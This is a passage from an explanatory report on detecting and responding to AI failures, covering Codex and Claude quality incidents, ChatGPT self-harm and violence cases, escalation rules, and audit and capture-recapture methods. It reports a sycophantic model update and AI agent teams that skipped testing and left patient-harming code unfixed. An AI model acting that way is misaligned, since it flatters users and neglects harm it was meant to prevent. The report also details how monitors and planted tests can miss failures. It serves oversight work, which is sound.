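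It did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more text, and this was happening in a growing share of sessions. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Complaints about slowness were partly right. Overall response times had improved, but in a few sessions the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits.

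The investigation also missed a fault that a software developer describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch). From October 1, Codex had been removing settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical software or use a graphics processor. Those programs often kept working without an error message, but much more slowly. The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day, 100 days after the fault first reached users. OpenAI credited the developer in its release notes and confirmed that the fault had made some work more than 10 times slower. The fault cannot explain the earliest complaints, which began in September. But it was present throughout the investigation, which found no large problem, and it seriously affected a minority of users.

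A user's complaint can be a good reason to investigate even when the user's explanation is wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some users who noticed the 2025 decline speculated that Anthropic was deliberately limiting quality or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand and attributed the decline to the three faults.

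Complaints are much less useful for rare and severe failures. Most of these incidents made a product less useful, and many of the affected users were programmers who could see that their code did not work. The sycophantic update was closer to a safety failure, since OpenAI linked such behaviour to concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It was also harder for users to judge, because people who enjoy being agreed with may see nothing to complain about. Even if one in 100 parents who received a wrong dose from the hypothetical assistant noticed and complained, the company would receive about one complaint every 10 days. The company would need someone like a pharmacist to recognise that this complaint mattered more than the thousands about style.

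### What the companies changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. Blocking launches on expert judgement will probably delay some harmless updates. How many depends on how often the experts are right when they flag a problem, which OpenAI has not reported.

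After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also added a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn criticising the apparent lack of unit tests and the plan to rely more on evaluations. Unit tests might have helped with some of these faults, but they did not catch the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning the following spring.

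That later episode is the closest thing to a test of Anthropic's 2025 remedies, and the results were mixed. Evaluations again missed problems that users had noticed. But the faults were in the coding tool, and Anthropic immediately confirmed that the underlying servers were working properly. In 2025, Anthropic took about a month to find and fix the first server fault. Better server checks may explain the improvement, though Anthropic does not say so.

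In April 2026, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run broad evaluations on each model with every system prompt change. Changes that might reduce intelligence would also get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. To test one remedy, Anthropic had its automated code reviewer re-examine the changes that caused the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered a single bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code.

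The most direct evidence for any of the remedies comes from OpenAI's investigation of Codex. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, which led them to several of the faults they found that week. OpenAI then made the investigating team permanent. The team had started other checks at the same time, so it is unclear how much the new feedback system achieved by itself.

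Each of the three main reports appeared within days of the last repairs, too early to include results from the promised changes. A lack of further reports would not show that the changes had worked, because the companies decide which incidents to publish.

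## Incidents in which a warning did not prevent harm

Sometimes a monitor detects a problem, even months before anyone is hurt, and the harm still happens. Whether a warning prevents harm depends on who receives it, what they are allowed or required to do about it, and how quickly they act.

### Flagged messages before a teenager's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no effective intervention followed. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

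The Raines' account is still one side's case, and OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to their lawsuit, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times, that his risk factors long predated his use of it, and that he had broken its terms of use. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on December 1, 2026, that families with similar claims were in a San Francisco courtroom to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

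Both sides' figures could be correct. A program can easily suggest a helpline 100 times, and neither figure shows that anyone at OpenAI read the messages. If the warnings continue after a first response has been repeated that often, that response probably isn't enough.

The 90% figure is a moderation classifier's score for whether a message contains a certain kind of content, not the probability that the writer will come to harm. Many people write about suicide without being in immediate danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At five minutes each, reading one conversation from each of 1.2 million people would take 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 people. A company could reduce that work by starting with users whose messages are flagged repeatedly.

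What monitoring shows can depend on whether it tracks the number of flagged messages or their share of all messages. The complaint alleges that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If those figures are right, his total use and his self-harm messages grew by roughly the same factor, so the share of his messages that raised a flag might have stayed almost flat while the number rose steeply.

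The family also objects to OpenAI's instructions to the model. According to the complaint, in May 2024 the company replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that allow trained staff to review signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account and alert the parents.

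### An account banned but not reported

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral.

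The reviewers may have correctly applied the rule, which required imminent planning and so would usually exclude someone who is dangerous but will not act for another eight months. The only lesser step O'Leary describes is the ban, which stopped the user's activity on that account but also stopped OpenAI from learning anything more from it. The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, even though it has a system for recognising banned users who return.

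By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referral. It can now refer a user who poses a risk of imminent violence but never discusses the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary writes that under the new protocol the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She made this judgement after the attack, when the account's importance was already known.

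She also writes that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", but does not say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before the attack, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria again might have led OpenAI to report this one in time. Nobody can know whether the police would then have prevented the shootings.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over what its attorney general called the company's "failure to notify law enforcement" (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). Survivors and witnesses are also suing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written to the community that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

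Outsiders may soon be able to judge the warning signs for themselves. A federal judge in California ruled on December 3 that most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs must become public on December 8, although OpenAI had argued for keeping them sealed (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). In *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), The Canadian Press reports that the company is also contesting a demand from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about the case.

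### A safety driver whom nobody supervised

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was likely. But Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

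At about 44 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 20 metres in a second. The delay may have been a reasonable protection against false alarms if a human could react in the meantime, but it made the operator's attention essential. The NTSB found that the operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. It gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the automation because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip.

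Besides faulting the operator, the NTSB listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced both to the company's inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB found that the weak supervision did more harm because Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

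Uber could have used the recordings to check whether its human monitors were paying attention, but it rarely did. Simply having a camera could still have reassured managers. Regular reviews could have revealed operators using their phones on earlier trips, when Uber could easily have warned them or changed their duties.

### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

In October 2025, a camera system that uses AI to look for guns raised an alert at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system had flagged a 16-year-old student's empty crisp packet. School security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who did not know about the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called for more police. Armed officers handcuffed the student, searched him and found no gun.

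Omnilert, the company behind the system, said that it had worked as intended because its purpose was to get a person to check the image quickly. By that standard it did work, and the human review worked too. The error came afterwards, when someone who could bring in the police received the alert but not its cancellation.

This false alert would count as a success in a report that gave only the share of false alerts that reviewers rejected. A more useful report would give the number of false alerts that led to action against someone, and the time each cancellation took to reach everyone who had received the alert.

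### Why these cases cannot settle where to set the threshold

All four cases became known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often people handle warnings well. To judge the decision of June 2025, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI's reviewers had seen and what those users did later. If the reviewers saw 1,000 such accounts and only one user hurt anyone, their decision looks much more defensible than if 50 did. Successful responses are also hard to recognise, because nobody can be certain that a person stopped by a referral would have attacked. And anyone who reads the warnings after a death knows which ones were important. The cases can still establish that particular breakdowns happen, such as a cancellation failing to reach the person who calls the police.

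Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 10 will attack someone in the coming year. Under a strict rule, the company reports five of the 10 and one in a million of the other users. Under a looser rule, it reports eight of the 10 and one in 100,000 of the others.

| Rule | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that concern an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 100 | 1 in 21 |
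| Looser | 8 | 1,000 | 1 in 126 |

The looser rule leads to reports on three more attackers and on 900 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 300 such people for each additional attacker. That may be justified if the police make a discreet inquiry, but it is much harder to defend if they arrive with guns drawn.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company published this number without a total for any earlier quarter, the number of users it came from, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The number could mean that OpenAI now finds people it used to miss, that it reports more harmless people, or both.

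One of the two news reports that OpenAI cited in support describes how police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. It is not known whether the referral was mistaken, but the lawyer's complaint about missing context is reasonable in principle, since a violent message can mean something different in a conversation about a novel.

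Referrals also raise a privacy objection, even if every one is correct. Staff have to read private conversations to decide whom to report, and a lower threshold means reading more conversations by people who have done nothing wrong. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop discussing violent or suicidal thoughts, including with a system that might have directed them to help. O'Leary acknowledges the conflict between privacy and public safety. The Tumbler Ridge case is a strong argument for a lower threshold, but it can't show on its own how much lower it should be.

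A company can reduce the conflict by adding steps between doing nothing and calling the police, each with its own threshold. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to fixate on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A mistaken pause does far less harm than a mistaken arrest, so a company needs less evidence to pause an account. But a pause, like a ban, may send a determined person elsewhere.

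OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, though Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular statistics. The most informative would be the number of accounts at each step, the number of decisions that later proved mistaken, and the results of a check of cases that staff had decided not to refer.

### Deciding in advance what an alert requires

An *escalation rule* states in advance who must respond to a warning, what evidence triggers each step, how soon each step must be taken, and who may stop the system. The table shows a possible rule for the hypothetical assistant that sometimes recommends dangerous doses of children's medicine.

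| Evidence | Step | Who takes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very high danger score from the classifier | Withhold the answer and tell the parent to call a pharmacist | Software | Before the parent sees the answer |
| Any other alert | Read the conversation | Pharmacist on duty | One hour |
| A confirmed dangerous dose | Send the parent a correction | The same pharmacist | Five minutes after confirming it |
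| Two confirmed errors about the same medicine | Turn off dosing advice for that medicine | The same pharmacist, without asking permission | Immediately |
| Cause still unknown a day later | Turn off all dosing advice | Head of safety | The same day |

Every step has one owner because a widely shared duty can go undone, as the interviews on the "responsibility vacuum" in hospitals suggested. The owner needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and someone who passes on an alert should remain responsible until the next person accepts it.

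Time limits for responding to a warning have to match how quickly the harm can happen. A parent may give the medicine within minutes, so software has to act first. A pharmacist who reads the conversation an hour later will often be too late to help that child, although confirming the error can still protect the next one. In the Uber crash, there was about a second to act, which is too little time for a person who must first look up. The Tumbler Ridge case allowed months, enough time for a second review or a later check on whether the user had returned.

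Meeting the one-hour limit also requires enough staff. Each day's alerts from the assistant take 84 hours to read, so the company would need three or four pharmacists reading at every hour, and more if alerts came in bunches. If it employs only one, most alerts will not be read within the limit.

Someone who sees the evidence early should have the power to stop the system. If the pharmacist has to persuade a product manager first, the system keeps giving bad advice while they discuss it. Turning off advice about one medicine for an afternoon usually does little harm and is easy to reverse, so one person's judgement can be enough. Restarting it should require a second person to check that the cause is gone. This reasoning does not apply to a car at speed, where sudden braking can itself cause a crash, or to reporting someone to the police, which is hard to undo.

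The Baltimore County and Tumbler Ridge cases suggest two further, easily overlooked rules. Anyone who cancels an alert should make sure that everyone who received it knows, and anyone about to call the police over an alert should first check whether it has been cancelled. When an organisation loosens its criteria for acting, it should also apply the new criteria to closed cases, starting with those that came closest to meeting the old ones.

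### When a team of AI agents finds the problem

Companies increasingly give work to teams of *AI agents*, models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a computer's files and programs. An agent that notices a danger outside its own task may leave it for the others to handle. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and have studied it in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s.

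*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so the results showed which one the agents sacrificed. Each ordinary team had a manager who divided up the work and eight coders who could not talk to one another.

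With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sensitivity about 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and only about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, is therefore weak evidence of how safely a team will work.

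The researchers then tried different ways of organising the teams. In one, the manager appointed a coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average results on the sepsis task across the five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in sensitivity over the ordinary team, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained by testing, finding and fixing harm |
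|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The group chat helped somewhat with two of the more capable models on this task, but it was unreliable overall and its gain was not statistically significant. Naming a safety lead helped on average, but unevenly with two of the models. Combining a lead with a document was the most reliable approach, and on the news task it brought teams close to a single agent's results with every model except Opus 4.6.

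Several arrangements that many organisations would consider sensible did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The gap remained when agents reviewed one another's work, even if the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. It also remained when coders had to report concerns to the manager, and when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any safety problem it saw. Coders in this last arrangement had much the same duty as a safety lead, including repairing other agents' work, but the duty was shared among eight agents instead of assigned to one.

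To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested less, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did discover it. Across all five models, accounting for testing and discovery reduced the estimated difference between single agents and teams from 24 points to 17. Accounting for attempted fixes as well reduced it to four. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from what agents did about a problem, as well as from whether they found it.

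The evidence for this explanation has some weaknesses. The model that read the records was given each program's results, so it may have been more likely to find neglect when the result was bad, although it was instructed to support each judgement with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in their decisions without making them test more.

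All the models came from one developer, Anthropic, and every agent in a team ran on the same model. The experiment does not show whether a safety lead would help as much in a team of people, or in one that mixes people and AI agents. A human lead might be overruled or have too many other duties, and the experiment tested neither condition.

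## Trials of methods for finding rare and severe failures

A response plan only helps with failures that somebody has found. Several methods can find failures that ordinary monitoring misses, or estimate how many remain. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from hospitals and airports, because they have used some of them for much longer than AI companies have.

### Random audits

In a random audit, an expert re-examines a random selection of the cases that a system has passed as safe. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose such audits for AI that would report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals traditionally audit discrepancies in radiologists' reports, but they can't do this if no radiologist reads the image, so radiologists could instead report a random selection of the X-rays that the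 AI had called normal. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of adverse events would be enough, because staff report few of the problems that medical devices cause. Fully autonomous reporting was still illegal in Britain when they wrote, because a person had to sign off every report.

An audit gives stronger evidence if the radiologist does not know what the AI concluded. A radiologist who knows that the AI has passed every image in a pile will expect to find nothing wrong. A hospital can avoid this by mixing the audit images into the normal worklist.

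Suppose a hospital's AI passes 20,000 X-rays a year as normal, and 40 of them show something serious. If radiologists re-read 1,000 of the 20,000 at random and recognise every problem, they will find two on average. At two minutes an image, this takes only about 33 hours a year. But there is a 13% chance that they find nothing, and by the rule of three, finding nothing would still be consistent with as many as 60 serious misses a year. For the hypothetical assistant, which gives dangerous answers in one conversation in 10,000, an expert reading conversations at random would need about 830 hours on average to find each failure.

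Checking cases directly can reveal far more harm than waiting for reports. *Trust but verify*, a study of a male circumcision programme in Zimbabwe, compared routine reports of complications at six sites with the rates reviewers found when they actively looked. The observed rates were higher, and the study estimates that the sites may have missed about 3,000 complications in three years. Only one site had forms that all agreed with one another over the three months reviewed. That site had recorded no complications on any of them, so a manager who judged the sites by their paperwork could easily have ranked it first.

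### Reviewing the riskiest cases first

Reviewers who select conversations at random spend most of their time on ordinary ones. Suppose the company can rank the assistant's 100,000 daily conversations by risk, and the riskiest 1,000 contain 8 of the 10 dangerous failures. If experts spend 250 hours reviewing those 1,000 and a random 2,000 of the others, they will find about 8 failures. If they spent the same time on 3,000 random conversations, they would find 0.3 on average.

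The two failures among the other 99,000 conversations are still very hard to find. If a random sample of 2,000 of those conversations contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, which would mean about 149 failures. The company may therefore have found 80% of its failures and still be unable to rule out that it has found only 5%.

To estimate the total number of failures, a statistician gives more weight to those the reviewers were less likely to select. A failure from the high-risk group counts once because the reviewers read that whole group. A failure from the low-risk sample counts 49.5 times because they read only one in 49.5 low-risk conversations. This estimate is right on average, but on 96% of days the reviewers find neither of the two low-risk failures and the estimate is 8. On almost all other days they find one, and the estimate is about 58. The company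 needs to combine results from many days to get an estimate that stays close to 10.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a refinement of this method on six datasets. They divided the cases into groups, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and favoured cases with high risk scores within each group. On images of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an average squared error about a ninth of that from random sampling. On breast cancer data, choosing by risk score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, because the wrong cases had high scores. Using the groups as well gave a 65% improvement over random sampling. On another set of digits, the score alone did better than the score and groups together.

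These results support the method for fairly common errors. Even the lowest error rate in the tests, 0.44%, was 44 times the assistant's rate of dangerous failures. The risk scores came from measures such as the model's own uncertainty, so a confident recommendation of the wrong dose would get a low risk score, and reviewers would be unlikely to check it.

*Defensive sampling* partly protects against a score that directs sampling toward the wrong questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on estimating very low error rates, found that failures cluster among certain kinds of question. Its method samples those kinds more heavily but always includes some ordinary questions, which keeps every kind of question in the sample and limits how much any one failure can count in the estimate.

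Targeted review can require people to check many flagged cases for each failure they find. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a study at two hospitals in which software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the reports radiologists had already written, and flagged 5,289 possible discrepancies. An outside radiologist judged that 47 of these contained relevant missed findings, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, most of them lung nodules. This amounts to about 151 flagged cases reviewed for each confirmed miss. Because the radiologists reviewed only flagged cases, we don't know how many misses the software failed to flag.

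Hospital record reviews have the same gap. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* combined eight studies covering 74,485 patient records. In all eight, nurses screened the records for warning signs, such as an unplanned readmission, and a physician then read only the records that had one. This process would have missed any patient whose harm left none of those signs.

Checking some groups more heavily than others may only slightly reduce the number of human reviews needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculated how many human reviews a project needs when a language model rates everything and people check a sample. Checking groups unevenly reduced that number by at most 12.9%, and only when the model predicted human ratings well for one group and badly for another.

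### Estimating unseen failures from overlap

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same *capture-recapture* method can estimate how many failures two monitors both missed.

Suppose one monitor finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first monitor found 20 of the second's 30, which suggests that it finds two-thirds of all failures. Since it found 40, the total should be about 60. In general,

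*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each monitor found and *m* is the number found by both. The two lists contain 50 different failures, so about 10 remain unseen. A common correction for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which here gives 59.5.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, applied this method to kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French hospital. A search of patient records found 445 cases, the national database of drug reactions contained 36, and 27 were in both. The estimated total was 593, with a 95% confidence interval from 485 to 702, so about 139 cases were on neither list. The database contained only 6% of the estimated total, although French health professionals must report such reactions.

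The calculation took little effort, but finding the cases required an expert to read patient records and decide which injuries were due to drugs. Someone must also match the two lists carefully. If nobody notices that the same failure is on both, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too high.

The method assumes that a failure found by one monitor is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. The French data give some reason to doubt this, because 28% of the patients in the reporting database had needed dialysis, compared with 7% of those found only in the hospital's records. If severe cases were also easier to find in the records, the lists overlapped more than the method assumes, and the true total was higher than 593.

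The estimate of unseen failures can be far too low when monitors share blind spots. In the earlier calculation about clean records, two monitors each miss 10% of failures, and 3.25% are missed by both because the monitors struggle with the same subtle answers. Out of 1,000 failures, each monitor finds 900, and about 832 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 973, which implies that fewer than six failures remain unseen, when the real number is more than 32. If the monitors specialise in different failures, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

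AI monitors are especially likely to have the same blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Each model was wrong on roughly a third. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one question, but this happened on 51. Kohli measures the panel's value as

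*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. Some of the errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But a company that relied on agreement among several AI judges would clearly be making a mistake if it treated them as independent.

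Pairing a model with a person may help. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some by people and some by language models, about which research records belonged in a review. Seven of the 316 eligible records each appeared in only one set, always a human one. However, the study counted a record as eligible only if at least one of four original workflows had selected it, so it could not count records that all four had missed.

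*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the overlap between two text classifiers to estimate the total number of relevant markets, including any that both had missed. It treated the estimate as a diagnostic because dependence between the classifiers would make it too low. A company can reasonably do the same with the failures its monitors find, and treat the estimate as a probable minimum when the monitors are alike. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* cites a preference for at least three sources, to reduce the problem of correlation between them. Even three sources cannot reveal a failure that none of them can detect.

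### Planted failures

A company can measure a monitor's sensitivity more directly by planting failures, because it knows how many it planted. If the monitor catches 180 of 200 planted failures, its measured sensitivity is 90% (95% confidence interval about 85% to 93%). If it also catches nine real failures a day, the company can estimate that 10 occur each day. This estimate is accurate only if real failures are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may not be true if the monitor has learned the same outdated guideline as the assistant.

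Planting takes little time compared with random audits. Adding 10 planted conversations a day to the reviewers' queue takes 50 minutes of reading a day and gives the company 200 results after 20 days. Reviewers also see failures more often, which may help them miss fewer real ones. Someone has to keep a separate record of the planted conversations so that they are not counted in the statistics and pharmacists do not try to contact the fictional parents in them.

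For years, airports have used *threat image projection*, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of real baggage. Screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they caught them, feedback they almost never get with real threats. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

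The planted images are not always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images from one airport. The average hit rate there was 88%. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

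Screeners might therefore learn to spot fakes instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so these visible flaws alone could inflate the score by at most about six percentage points. This calculation doesn't show how screeners would do with a threat that looks unlike anything in the image library.

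Planted tests can also stop without anyone noticing. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no image projection results in 2013. Some airports had the function switched off because of software problems with new X-ray machines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had no process to check that every airport submitted results. After the report, the agency issued new procedures for collecting the data, according to GAO.

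The TSA also tested screeners by having people carry banned items through checkpoints, about 6,500 times a year. It then hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than in the airports' own tests, so the earlier results had probably made them look better than they were. Officials suspected that screeners often knew a test was under way. Some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise, and used new employees or staff from other government agencies. Six months of further testing showed a smaller gap between the two sets of results, which officials attributed to better communication with the airports. A 2019 GAO follow-up found that covert testing had improved, but that the TSA needed to base more of its tests on risk and fix the vulnerabilities the tests revealed.

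An AI company could have people outside the monitoring team write and plant the failures, and could check each week that the expected number reached the reviewers.

Evidence from AI systems is much more limited. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) examined records from a project that used planted errors with AI judges in biomedical machine learning. Across 22 items, human reviewers confirmed 22 proposed errors, rejected nine, and added 79 concerns. The additions suggest that the planted errors covered only a small part of what reviewers cared about, but they can't be used to count the errors a detector missed, because nobody had searched the items completely. The paper also warns against using results from planted errors to estimate how often errors occur naturally.

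### Separate charts for small groups

A separate chart for each language, medicine or age group can show a decline that an overall average hides. Nash and colleagues recommend monitoring AI separately for different groups of patients, partly because some studies have found lower sensitivity for people from minority ethnic groups. But checking many charts produces many false alarms.

Suppose the assistant's company grades 30 answers a day for each of 40 groups, and the assistant normally gets 95% right. If the company raises an alarm whenever a group has five or more wrong answers in a day, each group has a 1.6% chance of a false alarm that day. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across all 40 is 47%. Raising the threshold to seven wrong answers cuts this to about 2%.

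The higher limit, which corrects for many comparisons, still detects large declines well but makes moderate ones harder to find. If accuracy in one group falls to 60%, the chart raises an alarm on 98% of days. If it falls to 85%, the chart does so on only 15% of days, compared with 48% at the lower limit.

A second sample solves much of this problem. The company can keep the limit at five but grade 120 fresh answers from the same group after each alarm. It then treats the decline as real only if 12 or more of those answers are wrong. With this check, it mistakes a false alarm for a real decline on about 1% of days and still detects a fall to 85% on about 45% of days. When nothing is wrong, the check adds an average of about 75 answers a day to the 1,200 the company already grades, which take 100 hours at five minutes each.

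There is little evidence of how well such charts work in practice. The few alerts in the NHS study by Luis and colleagues, for example, may have been due to chance. The charts also depend on someone choosing the right groups. They are a poor way to find dangerous failures as rare as the assistant's. Even if the groups together represented all the traffic, 1,200 graded answers a day would contain only about one such failure every eight days.

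### Investigating single cases and near misses

A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because someone intervened or because of luck. Investigating one can reveal a class of failures that hasn't shown up in any statistics.

Suppose a parent complains that the assistant recommended far too much of a children's syrup. An investigator repeats the question, finds that the assistant confuses two strengths of the syrup, and searches stored conversations for other mentions of it. The search turns up 25 more wrong doses, 20 of which set off no alert. The company can then correct the assistant, add the error to its classifier's training data, and plant similar errors to test its reviewers.

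Aviation relies heavily on incident reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation, and people who report their own unintentional mistakes get some protection from penalties. These reports can reveal causes that an accident rate cannot, such as distraction, which stood out in the 143 incidents from Gawron's review. Proving that the reports have prevented accidents is much harder, because flying has become safer for many reasons at once.

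Investigators can study only the cases they hear about, so they have nothing to study at a site that reports no complications, like the one in Zimbabwe. In the French hospital, the few drug reactions that reached the national database were more serious than the rest. Of the reported kidney injuries, 53% were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only in patient records. Causes of milder injuries would therefore be harder to find in the database, even if some of those causes could kill other patients.

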